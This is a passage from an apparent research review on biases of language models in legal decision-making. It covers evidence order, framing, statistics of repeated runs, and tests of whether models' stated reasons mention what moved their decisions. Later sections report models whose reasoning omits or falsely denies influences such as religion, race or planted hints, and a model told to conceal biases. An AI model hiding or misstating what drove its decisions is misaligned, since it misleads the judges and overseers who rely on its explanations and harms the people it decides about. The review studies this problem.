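Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its own earlier answer. This would explain why its final rating rose when incriminating evidence came first, since its interim rating was probably high. The explanation fits poorly when exonerating evidence came first, because people's interim ratings then averaged about 4.2. A similar interim rating from GPT-4o should have held its final rating down, but the final rating rose from 4.77 to 6.04. The published analysis covers only final ratings, not the model's interim ones.

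Research outside law has found that models' judgments can shift toward or away from what they saw earlier. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which an earlier score for the same item anchored a model's judgment, and one by Chen and colleagues in which models scored documents lower after seeing highly relevant ones, a contrast effect. Contrast could make incriminating evidence seem stronger after exonerating evidence, but it would not explain the rise when the exonerating evidence came second.

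Asking an extra question may also raise GPT-4o's final ratings, whatever the model answers. Bessis and colleagues propose replacing the interim rating with a neutral question unrelated to guilt. If the final ratings still rose, the cause would be the extra question rather than an early judgment of guilt.

The effect of an earlier answer also seems to depend on the model. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, asked models to decide 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. They then presented an argument for the opposite result, either on its own or as a reply to the model's earlier decision. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides in 11% of trials when it saw the argument on its own and in 55% when its earlier decision was included. For GPT-5.1 on a low reasoning setting, including the earlier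 decision lowered the rate from 19% to 6%.

Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A user who answers a decision with a counterargument appears to want a different decision, whereas in the Polish cases the model only received the rest of the file. Developers who want software to give a provisional view before a final one would therefore have to test the effect on their own model and sequence of messages.

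### Three prompts meant to reduce the bias

Bessis and colleagues also tried three alternative system prompts, with 720 runs for each:

- Legal expert: the model was to act as an expert and be impartial, fair and accurate.
- Careful: the model was to take its time and reason thoroughly.
- Ready to justify: the model was also to be prepared to defend its rating by referring to details of the case.

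The table shows how much each prompt changed the order effect, averaged over runs with and without an interim rating. Under the basic prompt, this average was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Careful | −0.32 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Ready to justify | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.39 |

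The careful prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a fifth but did not reduce GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating almost doubled its order effect. None of the prompts reliably changed the rise that followed GPT-4o's interim rating. In GPT-5.2, the legal expert prompt increased the effect of the interim rating by 0.16 points, and the ready-to-justify prompt increased it by 0.23 points.

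The models had to answer with only a number, so even the model that was told to be ready to justify its rating never wrote a justification. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about what reasons a model would give, or whether it would mention the order of the evidence. Bessis and colleagues deliberately did not ask for a chain of thought, because a model that reasons in writing may make interim judgments of its own. The size of the order effect could be quite different if a model wrote out its reasoning before giving a rating.

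### Which party's argument comes first

In another test, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which the two parties and their arguments appeared. They tested 20 set-ups, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. The share of trials in which the winner changed ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning.

Most set-ups did not consistently favour one position. In the published results, seven of the 20 had a significant preference, two for the party presented first and five for the party presented second. The text's count of eight includes a Gemini set-up whose result is not significant.

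Some decisions would have changed even if the arguments had not been reversed. Suttle and Lillis compare the changes with how often each model gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments, which was 92% for one Gemini set-up. At that consistency, two independent runs can disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Reversing the arguments changed only 11% of Gemini's decisions, so chance alone may explain its result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so chance would change at most 6% of its decisions. Its decisions changed in 18% of trials, which suggests a real effect of order.

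Models do not always favour what they read last. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* reports that its simulated jurors had "sticky early impressions". The jurors read the background and evidence together before hearing the defendant's statement, which was an emotional appeal rather than new evidence.

### Gains, losses and settlement offers

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same outcome lead to different choices. *CogBias* (2026) gives the classic example, a choice between programmes to fight a disease, where "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same result. People tend to prefer the certain option when outcomes are described as gains, and to take more risks when they are described as losses.

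Settlement talks have a similar structure. Suppose a plaintiff can accept $60,000 or go to trial with a 60% chance of winning $100,000. The plaintiff is choosing between gains, while the defendant faces the same sums as losses. A judge encouraging settlement might find the offer more attractive from the plaintiff's side, although the expected value is the same. In 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that the magistrate judges they tested were susceptible to both framing and anchoring.

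*FramingQA* (2026) tested models on differently worded questions about law, medicine and finance. It found that a model can have moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency, answering correctly under one wording and failing under another. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random word choice can't explain the changes. But the legal tasks were deliberately simple. For example, they left out the exceptions to the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand evidence. They also tested the wording of questions, not whether a judge would see a settlement as a gain or a loss.

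*CogBias* also cites two studies from 2024 in which models showed gain and loss framing effects comparable to those in people. Training to follow instructions sometimes made the effects stronger.

### A stable choice with shifting probabilities

Imperatrice and colleagues, who ran the dice experiment on Jev, also tested the model on gain and loss framing in a non-legal setting. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, once in the original wording of the human experiment and once in an edited scenario.

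In the original human study, the share of participants choosing the certain option fell from 72% in the gain version to 22% in the loss version. Jev's share fell only from 100% to 97%. It chose the gamble in 15 of 500 responses to the loss version, all when the gamble was listed first.

The underlying probabilities changed much more than the recorded choices. In the original scenario, the loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. Jev's confidence scores imply that the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% to about 60%. The certain option remained the more likely answer, so the recorded choice usually stayed the same.

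In the edited scenario, the loss wording instead lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. With only two scenarios, it is hard to tell which difference in the text caused the reversal. A correction that assumed losses always make Jev more willing to gamble would have made the second result worse.

These probabilities matter when software uses them directly. If a program sends a case to a person whenever the probability of the preferred answer is below 80%, a change of wording can determine whether anyone reviews the case, even when Jev's answer stays the same.

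### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a negligence case, a judge who knows about an accident has to decide whether the defendant should have foreseen it. Similarly, a court in a patent case may have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* cites evidence that federal judges show hindsight bias, and notes that the US appeals court for patent cases has developed rules to counter it.

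The outcome can sometimes be useful evidence. An accident gives some reason to think that the risk was not tiny, so a higher estimate is not automatically a mistake. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem in a non-legal test. The model has to estimate what independent evaluators who don't know the true value would say. In one version, the model is told that value. If its estimate then moves towards the true value, the model has failed to set aside something the evaluators could not know.

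*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that is closer to a negligence case. When models compared clinical timelines, knowing the outcome shifted their judgments in a way consistent with hindsight bias. A court deciding a medical negligence claim has much the same task, because it must judge a doctor's decisions using only what the doctor could have known at the time.

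A legal version of this test would need invented events, because a model may have learned the outcome of a real accident or patent dispute during training and could use it even if the file leaves it out.

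## What repeated answers from one model can show

In their study of evidence order, Bessis and colleagues compared 720 runs per model and prompt with 715 ratings from people. The human ratings came from 120 people with different training and experience, while each set of 720 runs came from one model. Adding people gives a better estimate of how judges, lawyers or lay people generally decide, but adding runs only improves the estimate of how one model responds to one prompt.

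### Runs and participants

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers to a prompt may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs, but they all depend on the same network and training. Researchers who count them as separate participants inflate their sample size and get confidence intervals that are too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares the runs to one person reading 40 sentences in an experiment, which gives 40 observations from one reader.

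Human experiments that use a single case have a similar limit. If 700 judges sentence the same shoplifter, the results provide little evidence about sentences for fraud. But they do support a conclusion about judges, while 700 runs of one model don't support any conclusion about models in general.

A researcher who wants to know how much an irrelevant detail changes theft sentences on average therefore needs more cases rather than more runs. For one model, the uncertainty of the estimate is:

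standard error = √(τ²/k + 2s²/(k × n))

Here k is the number of cases, and n is the number of runs for each of the two versions of a case. s is the standard deviation between runs on identical text, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across cases. Extra runs shrink only the part of the formula that contains s. In the invented example below, s is two months and τ is one month.

| Cases | Runs per version | Total runs | Standard error |
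|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 720 | 0.43 months |
| 6 | 600 | 7,200 | 0.41 months |
| 60 | 6 | 720 | 0.20 months |

Running the same six cases ten times as often barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 720 runs over 60 cases halves it. Treating the 720 runs on six cases as 720 participants would leave out τ and give a standard error of 0.15 months, about a third of the correct figure.

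*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends averaging the runs for each prompt into one figure, or using statistical methods that group answers by model and case. When a study covers only a few models, it recommends treating the differences between them as describing only those models.

### Small shifts and large standardised effects

With enough runs, almost any shift becomes statistically significant. In the dice experiment by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev's mean sentence was 0.302 months longer after a sum of 9 than after a sum of 3. The published confidence interval implies that Jev's answers to the same text had a standard deviation of only about 0.07 months, or two days. With 500 runs on each side, even a difference of seven hours would have been significant.

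The small spread also inflates the standardised effect *d*, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. For Jev, *d* is about 4. If Jev's sentences had a standard deviation of two months, the same nine-day difference would give a *d* of 0.15.

Bystranowski and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.91 in legal experiments without a control group. Jev's *d* was more than four times as large, which would make it seem more susceptible to anchors than people are, but its sentences moved less than an eighth as many months as the junior lawyers' did.

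Jev's spread is especially narrow because each of its scores is an average over many possible sentences. Chatbots' answers often vary little too. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work on a "correct-answer effect", in which a large share of a model's answers fall into the same category. In the mock trial by Sun and colleagues, a five-point rise in guilt ratings would have given a *d* of about 1.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 0.2 for the human jurors, because Claude's ratings varied much less.

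The standard deviation among people mostly reflects disagreement between individuals, while the standard deviation among a model's runs reflects chance in the choice of words, which a researcher can reduce by lowering the temperature. Lowering the temperature could therefore double a model's *d* without changing its average sentence. Reporting the difference in months or dollars avoids this problem, and that difference is also what matters to the defendant.

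### The Haifa studies of consistency

Low variation may be an advantage in a judge, since similar offenders should receive similar sentences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a University of Haifa study, the models varied less than the 123 retired judges. The researchers tried prompts that contained only the task, prompts with worked examples, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

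The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. All the models deviated less from this average than the judges did. The researchers infer that models that beat this minimal standard are closer to "any plausible ground truth", and that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

A model's sentences can be closer than the judges' own to the judges' average and still be further from the right sentence. Suppose that five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. Their average is 6 years, and they deviate from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 4 years deviates by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges when accuracy is measured against their average. But if the right sentence is 8 years, the model is wrong by 4 years every time,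 while the judges are wrong by 2.8 years on average.

The judges' average is a good benchmark only if their errors mostly cancel out, which shared errors do not. If most judges give longer sentences after a high demand from the prosecutor, their average is too high, and a model that matches it has the same bias. Distance from the average also does not show the direction of the difference, so a model that is two years too lenient gets the same score as one that is two years too harsh.

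The comparison also favours any method that reduces variation. If a court averaged the sentences that three judges chose independently, the standard deviation would fall by about 42% and the results would usually lie closer to the overall average, even though no judge had become less biased.

A pilot study from the same university, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real court sentences instead of fictional cases. It found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts', were similarly severe, and were significantly consistent both between runs and between models. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024, so the models are probably at least two years old. The data file is 4.4 kilobytes, which suggests a small sample.

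A strong correlation with real sentences shows that a model distinguishes serious cases from minor ones, but it is a weak test for bias. If a model gave women sentences 10% longer than men's in otherwise identical cases, the correlation would hardly change, because sentences for a minor theft and a violent robbery differ by much more than that. And if the courts were biased, a model would need the same bias to match their sentences perfectly.

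Agreement between models is also less reassuring than agreement between judges who reached their views separately, since developers train models on much of the same text. GlobeNewswire's press release *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) describes less agreement in a non-legal study by Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman, which included more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about a thousand people. Models and people made decisions such as how much to lend to a small business owner. The models sometimes disagreed about which traits to reward, and their demographic biases could be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger.

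A model can be consistent because it makes the same error every time. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), which compared models with human decisions in 150 parole cases, reports a consistent bias towards rehabilitation. When judges differ in their biases, an offender's sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case. If every court used the same biased model, that variation would disappear, but the bias would harm every offender in the affected group.

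### When a model may know the experiment

Textbooks and articles describe the classic experiments on human judgment, usually along with the typical error and the correct answer. A model trained on such a description might repeat the error and appear to share the human bias, or it might give the correct answer and appear unbiased.

Imperatrice and colleagues found a striking contrast when they tested Jev on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is impossible under the rules of probability:

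P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Jev had to choose whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had this occupation and also belonged to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 runs on the original version from human research, and in none of the 500 runs on an edited version. Its mean confidence was at least 94% on the edited version. The published probabilities imply lower confidence on the original, between 73% and 87% depending on the order of the options.

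All 500 runs of the original gave the same answer, so the other 499 added almost nothing to the first. Anyone who had tested only the original would have concluded that Jev does not commit the fallacy, and the identical answers would have made that conclusion look very secure.

The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It was always right in 11 scenarios and always wrong in nine, so repeated runs produced no variation in two thirds of them. In two of the others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

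Pseudoreplication can make a margin of error far too small, as it would in these results. If the 15,000 responses were independent, the 54% error rate would have a margin of about 0.8 percentage points. If each scenario is counted as one observation, the margin calculated from the published counts is roughly 17 points. This larger margin still assumes that the 30 scenarios are a fair sample of such problems.

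Imperatrice and colleagues say the contrast does not establish that Jev had memorised the original task. The edited version differed in wording as well as familiarity, and either could have caused the errors. Jev also answered correctly in all 500 runs on each of three adapted verbal puzzles, so unfamiliar wording does not always lead it to make errors. Their dice test had no edited version for comparison. If Jev did recognise the famous experiment, this did not remove the effect of the dice.

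Legal researchers have dealt with this risk in different ways. For *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu altered vignettes from earlier research so that the models would not recall them. Nunes and colleagues wrote new cases after the models' training data ended. Posner and Saran reused the war-crimes appeal, which Spamann and Klöhn had described in a 2016 article. The judges in that article followed sympathy instead of precedent, and GPT-4o did the opposite, so it was not simply copying them. But a model that had learned the article's point, that sympathy should not decide such a case, might also have followed precedent.

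Changing names and details protects against a model recalling the exact words. The model may still recognise the type of test, because a line about dice at the start of a sentencing problem is an obvious clue even when the crime is new. It could also recognise the test without mentioning it, so asking whether the case looks familiar would not be a reliable check.

Rewording test items also weakens the comparison with people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, which its developers had trained on answers from psychological experiments. Models also differed widely from one another on new items. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human answers for every new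 application.

Results from people who read the original vignette are therefore not a proper human baseline for an altered one. To have both an unfamiliar text and a matching baseline, researchers need to give the new text to people as well.

### Answer format, role, language and version

Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev for the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with a bad project because they have already spent money on it. As with gain and loss framing, Jev's probabilities moved more than its choices. It rejected further investment in all 2,000 runs, but in the original task, its mean probability of investing rose from 1% without earlier spending to between 6% and 7% with it.

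A yes-or-no answer can hide a small influence, but it can also exaggerate one. Suppose a model convicts whenever it gives guilt a probability above 50%, and an irrelevant detail adds ten percentage points. If the probability rises from 30% to 40%, the verdict stays the same, but if it rises from 45% to 55%, every verdict changes. Answers given as prison terms or damages have no such threshold.

The role assigned to a model can change what counts as bias. The Haifa pilot was about predicting criminal sentences. If courts punish men more severely than women for the same crime, an accurate model must predict longer sentences for men. The same answers would be biased if the model's task were to decide what each person deserved. The role can also change the answers, as it did when Katz and Zamir asked models to predict judges' decisions.

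The participants in Bessis and colleagues' human baseline had read the cases in Polish, while the models received an English translation. If a phrase sounds more incriminating in one language, the ratings could differ even if people and models judge alike. Running each model in both languages would show how much the language affects its ratings.

The model version may matter most. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, gives scores for the models that made errors in Posner and Saran's repeat of the car accident experiment. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made none. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the legally correct result in 92% of cases, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both scored 50%, close to the judges' 52%. Testing only GPT-4.1 would have suggested that models follow the law about as often as judges do.

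A product name does not always identify the system tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that answers can shift when a developer updates a model or a researcher changes the temperature or prompt, so an effect found with one set-up may not hold for another. Imperatrice and colleagues state that they tested Jev 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026, but they ran the original and edited tasks separately and cannot rule out that the service changed in between.

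### What a sound replication would report

A sound replication of the dice study might use 30 new theft cases that the researchers keep unpublished until testing ends. They would write each case in three wordings with the same legal content. The prosecutor would demand either three or nine months, and the researchers would run each combination ten times, for a total of 1,800 runs per model (30 × 3 × 2 × 10).

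The researchers would average across runs and wordings to get one effect per case, in months, and calculate the confidence interval from those 30 effects. They would report each model separately, because even five or six models are too few to represent all models. They would also report the effect under each wording, because large effects in opposite directions under different wordings could average to nearly zero.

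Runs are so cheap that researchers can try many combinations of prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers, and some combinations will show a bias by chance. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns about this problem, known as multiple testing. Researchers can limit it by committing to a main analysis in advance and publishing the results for every prompt they tried, along with the exact model version, the dates and the temperature.

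Recruiting judges is much harder than running a model many times. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* proposes using models to choose which published studies to retest on people. Legal researchers could similarly test many cases on models and then give some of them to judges. They would need to include some cases in which the models showed no effect, or they would miss biases that only people have.

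The judges would read the same text as the models and answer in the same format. Each judge would see only a few cases, with one demand in each. The report could then compare the judges' shift in months with each model's, and give the spread of the judges' sentences separately.

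## Whether a model's stated reasons mention what moved its decision

If a model recommends a sentence and explains it in writing, the judge can check the explanation for improper considerations. This safeguard works only if the explanation mentions what influenced the decision. To test whether it does, researchers vary one detail of a case, confirm that the decisions change, and count how often the stated reasons mention the detail's influence.

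### Counting changes and admissions

The test uses two rates. The verdict shift rate is the share of decisions that flip between two versions of a case. The acknowledgement rate covers only the pairs of versions whose decision changed:

acknowledgement rate = changed pairs in which the reasons admit the detail's influence ÷ all changed pairs

In an invented example, a model decides 200 burglary cases twice, choosing each time between prison and a suspended sentence. One version of each case adds that the defendant was born abroad, which is assumed to be legally irrelevant. The decision changes in 50 of the 200 cases, so the verdict shift rate is 25%. The table sorts those 50 cases by what the model wrote about the defendant's birthplace in its reasons.

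| Type of statement | Invented wording | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "The burglary was planned, so prison is necessary." | 30 |
| Mention | "The defendant, who was born abroad, broke in at night." | 10 |
| Denial | "His birthplace is noted but irrelevant." | 7 |
| Admission | "His foreign birth weighs in favour of prison." | 3 |

The acknowledgement rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. A researcher who counted every reference to the birthplace would report 40%.

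A model's denial that a fact influenced its decision can mislead readers more than silence does, because the reassurance is probably false when the decision has changed. The denial may be true if the decision stayed the same. In the war-crimes appeal, for example, GPT-4o's dismissals of the sympathetic facts were probably accurate, because those facts did not affect its decisions.

Chance also limits how high the acknowledgement rate can go. If two runs on identical text disagree in 5% of cases, about 10 of the 50 changes would probably have happened anyway. Even if the model's stated reasons mentioned every real influence, they would do so in only about 40 of the 50 pairs, or 80%. When the decision is a sentence in months, researchers also have to decide how large a difference counts as a change, because almost every pair may differ slightly.

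### From planted hints to planted numbers

The method comes from research on chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for example by including a suggested answer in the prompt. According to *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), those models' reasoning justified the answer without revealing the manipulation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with and without a hint that contained the answer. The models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

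In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading or irrelevant text into 500 school mathematics problems. In one problem, whose answer was 71, the added sentence described a nearby sign displaying the number 72. GPT-4o flagged irrelevant numbers like this in 3.8% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4 in 58.8%. Across all three kinds of inserted text (irrelevant numbers, off-topic sentences and a friend's wrong answer), the rates were 13.0% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

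These figures do not measure admission in the sense used here. For irrelevant numbers, the scoring rule required a word such as "irrelevant" or "ignore" in the same sentence as the source of the number, so a typical response that counts is one denying that the number mattered. The rates also cover all responses, although the inserted text turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only about 1% of them. Irrelevant numbers did this five times for each model. GPT-4o flagged the number in its reasoning in none of its five cases, and Claude did so in one. Claude was clearly better at pointing out suspicious material, but five cases are too few to show whether it would do so when the material affected its answer.

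*Beyond Accuracy* treats acknowledgement as a feature of the written text, not as evidence of what caused the answer. The two models it tested made almost the same number of errors, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the large difference in acknowledgement between them.

### Loans, jobs and university places

Turpin and Chen knew which influence they had planted. A court that buys a model doesn't know which details to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that looks for such details automatically. It searches for what they call unverbalised biases, details that shift a model's decisions but that its chain of thought does not cite as a reason. The search has five steps:

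1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and passes three from each group to a language model, which suggests details that might matter. This model does not see the tested model's decisions.
2. For each suggested detail, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that promotes the detail and one that removes or weakens it. Another model checks that nothing else important has changed. This check removed 42% of the candidate details.
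3. The tested model decides the original applications. If it cites a detail as a consideration in more than 30% of its responses, the system drops that detail.
4. The tested model then decides both versions of a growing number of applications. The system examines the pairs with different decisions and drops the detail if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.
5. A statistical test compares changes in one direction with changes in the other. The threshold is stricter when there are more details to test.

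The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both decisions are the same. If the detail has no effect, rejections that become approvals should be about as common as approvals that become rejections. Random variation between runs should therefore not look like a bias, even though the model decides each version only once.

The seven models screened 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models had at least one unverbalised bias of each kind.

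| Task | In favour of women | In favour of racial or ethnic minorities | Other biases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish ability (1 model) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | English proficiency (3), formal writing (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from a minority religion than for those from the majority religion. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one, and the stated reason was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, and the stated reason was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response mentioned religion. Across the loan applications whose decision changed with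 religion, 12.4% of responses mentioned religion in their reasoning.

Even the 12.4% figure probably overstates how often the model's stated reasons included religion as an influence. Arcuschin and colleagues count a statement that religion is "not a factor" as citing it, so some of the cases they counted may be denials.

The 30% limit has the opposite effect, because it excludes some biases that the stated reasons usually hide. If the reasoning cited a detail in 35% of changed decisions, the system would drop that detail, even though a reader would miss its influence in the other 65%. The search also can't find a bias that no model suggested.

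The researchers checked the system by giving Gemma 3 27B artificial biases and telling it either to conceal them or to state them openly. The system found 85% of the concealed biases and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. On 100 responses, the software that looks for citations agreed with two human readers 84% of the time. Its errors were mostly false reports that the model had cited a detail, which made it more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one that didn't exist.

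In an earlier study with the same job applications, Karvonen and Marks found effects of 6 to 12 points, compared with 3 to 5 points here. They also found that written reasoning reduced the bias. Asking a model to reason in writing may therefore make its decisions fairer without revealing the remaining bias.

### Mentioning race is not the same as admitting its influence

GPT-4.1's reasoning mentioned one race-related detail in 6% of responses to the original applications, compared with 67.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In one response, Grok inferred from the name Shanice that an applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model they tested.

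In university admissions, Grok sometimes acknowledged treating an applicant's background as an advantage, saying that it "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it denied that such details mattered, calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The 67.5% figure counts both kinds of mention, and it comes from applications that nobody had yet varied. It is therefore not an acknowledgement rate as defined above, and neither is the 6% for GPT-4.1.

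Openness also explains only part of Grok's good result. The search found 30 unverbalised biases in the other six models, and 27 of them were not unverbalised biases in Grok. Grok mentioned the relevant detail in 10 of those cases, and in the other 17 the detail had no significant effect on its decisions. Two of the remaining three were preferences for job applicants with Black-sounding names, so Grok can fail to cite race when it affects a decision, even though it often discusses race.

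In a comparison by Arcuschin and colleagues, reasoning training did not make a model more open about what influenced its decisions. They compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training. On loans, the system dropped 97.0% of candidate details for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for the other model because the model's reasoning cited them. It found the same number of unverbalised biases in each model, though the biases differed. The percentages cover all the details suggested for a loan decision, probably including many legitimate ones, so they are too broad to measure how open the models are about race or gender. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and one task.

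### Models that grade texts

The clearest examples of stated reasons that omit an influence on the decision come from research on models that grade texts. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. False labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, and none of the reasons mentioned them. When the texts were answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time if its label said 2025 and 42% if it said 1950.

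*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and to labels for the author's race, gender, age and education. Most acknowledgement rates were at or near zero. The date labels produced two exceptions on factual questions, where Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Swapping the labels still changed how often these models chose the first text, by 37 and 32 percentage points. On creative writing, their acknowledgement rates were 0% and 5%. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the same task, though it never mentioned the date.

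Both papers calculate the verdict shift from the difference between two selection rates, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and the true share of changed verdicts may be higher. Both papers also measure acknowledgement over all judgments, including those that the labels did not change. This makes no difference when the rate is zero, but some of Qwen's 57% may come from judgments that the date did not affect. The models gave only brief reasons, and longer ones might have mentioned the labels more often.

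### No direct test on sentences or verdicts

The tests described above all concern other tasks. No published study appears to vary an extralegal factor in a sentencing or verdict vignette and measure how often a model's stated reasons mention its influence, though one may exist in a law journal.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* comes close to testing whether a model's stated reasons mention what moved its decision. In the study, 20 models played jurors and produced 432,000 decisions with brief reasons, both with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the statement changed the severity of the verdict in 14% to 32% of comparisons. The data are public, so other researchers could sort the reasons for changed verdicts by whether they omit the statement, mention it, deny that it affected the verdict or admit that it did.

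Some of the statements raise self-defence or another legal defence, which a juror may properly cite. A cleaner test would compare defendants with different backgrounds who face the same evidence and make no statement.

The models also checked whether each verdict fitted its reasons and produced a new decision if it didn't. This makes the reasons and the verdict agree more often, but it doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdict, because a biased verdict with a suitable legal reason would pass the check.

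*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) is the closest legal test, though it examines the reverse question of whether a legal authority that a model names affects its decision. Models decided human rights cases with the facts unchanged but the legal question replaced. For example, a model first decided whether the facts violated the right to private life, then whether they violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. In this comparison, the models named the right they were asked about in 80% to 100% of cases, but their verdicts changed in only 31% to 59%.

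The gap is smaller than it looks, because the same conduct can violate both rights or neither, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this and regard cases in which the correct answers differ as the better test. The prompt also told the models to name the authority, which they usually did by repeating the question in their first sentence. However, rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the legal question may be sensitivity to wording.

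Their lowest figures come from a task in which the model chose the correct summary of a precedent from five options. When the researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, between 0% and 22% of the answers changed. But the correct answer stayed the same, so a model that relied on the text and ignored the name was reading the case properly.

Hiring and loan decisions resemble sentencing in that the model reads a file about one person, makes a decision and gives reasons. Models therefore probably don't always mention extralegal influences when sentencing. The rates probably don't carry over to sentencing, since Qwen's fell from 57% to 5% when only the type of text changed. Courts may also openly consider poverty or parenthood, so a model may cite these details more readily than race.

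### Reasoning that the user never sees

Researchers can count acknowledgements only in the text that the developer makes available. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. The model produced internal reasoning (which OpenAI charged for but did not disclose), a summary of that reasoning, and a final assessment with a decision.

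The internal reasoning averaged 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with about 960 to 1,340 for the final assessment. Half of the summaries were empty with the simplest prompt, 20% when the prompt included a step-by-step legal test, and 7% when it included a test that the model had derived from the Court's own guide.

In an acknowledgement test, the factor that moved the decision could appear in the model's internal reasoning but not in its published assessment. A court that received only the assessment would then not learn of the factor, even though the model had mentioned it. If the factor were missing from both, access to the internal reasoning would not help. The court could not distinguish these cases from the assessment alone, and Raina and colleagues warn that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

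The study did not vary an extralegal factor, so it has no acknowledgement rate. It does show that the thoroughness of the written reasons was a poor guide to whether the decision matched the Court's. Three law students rated how thoroughly the assessments covered each step of the legal test. The step-by-step prompt raised their average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the share of decisions that matched the Court's did not improve. It was 77%, the same as for always predicting a violation. Across 60 assessments, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was only 0.08, though with just 22 distinct cases, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

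### Why one run is not enough

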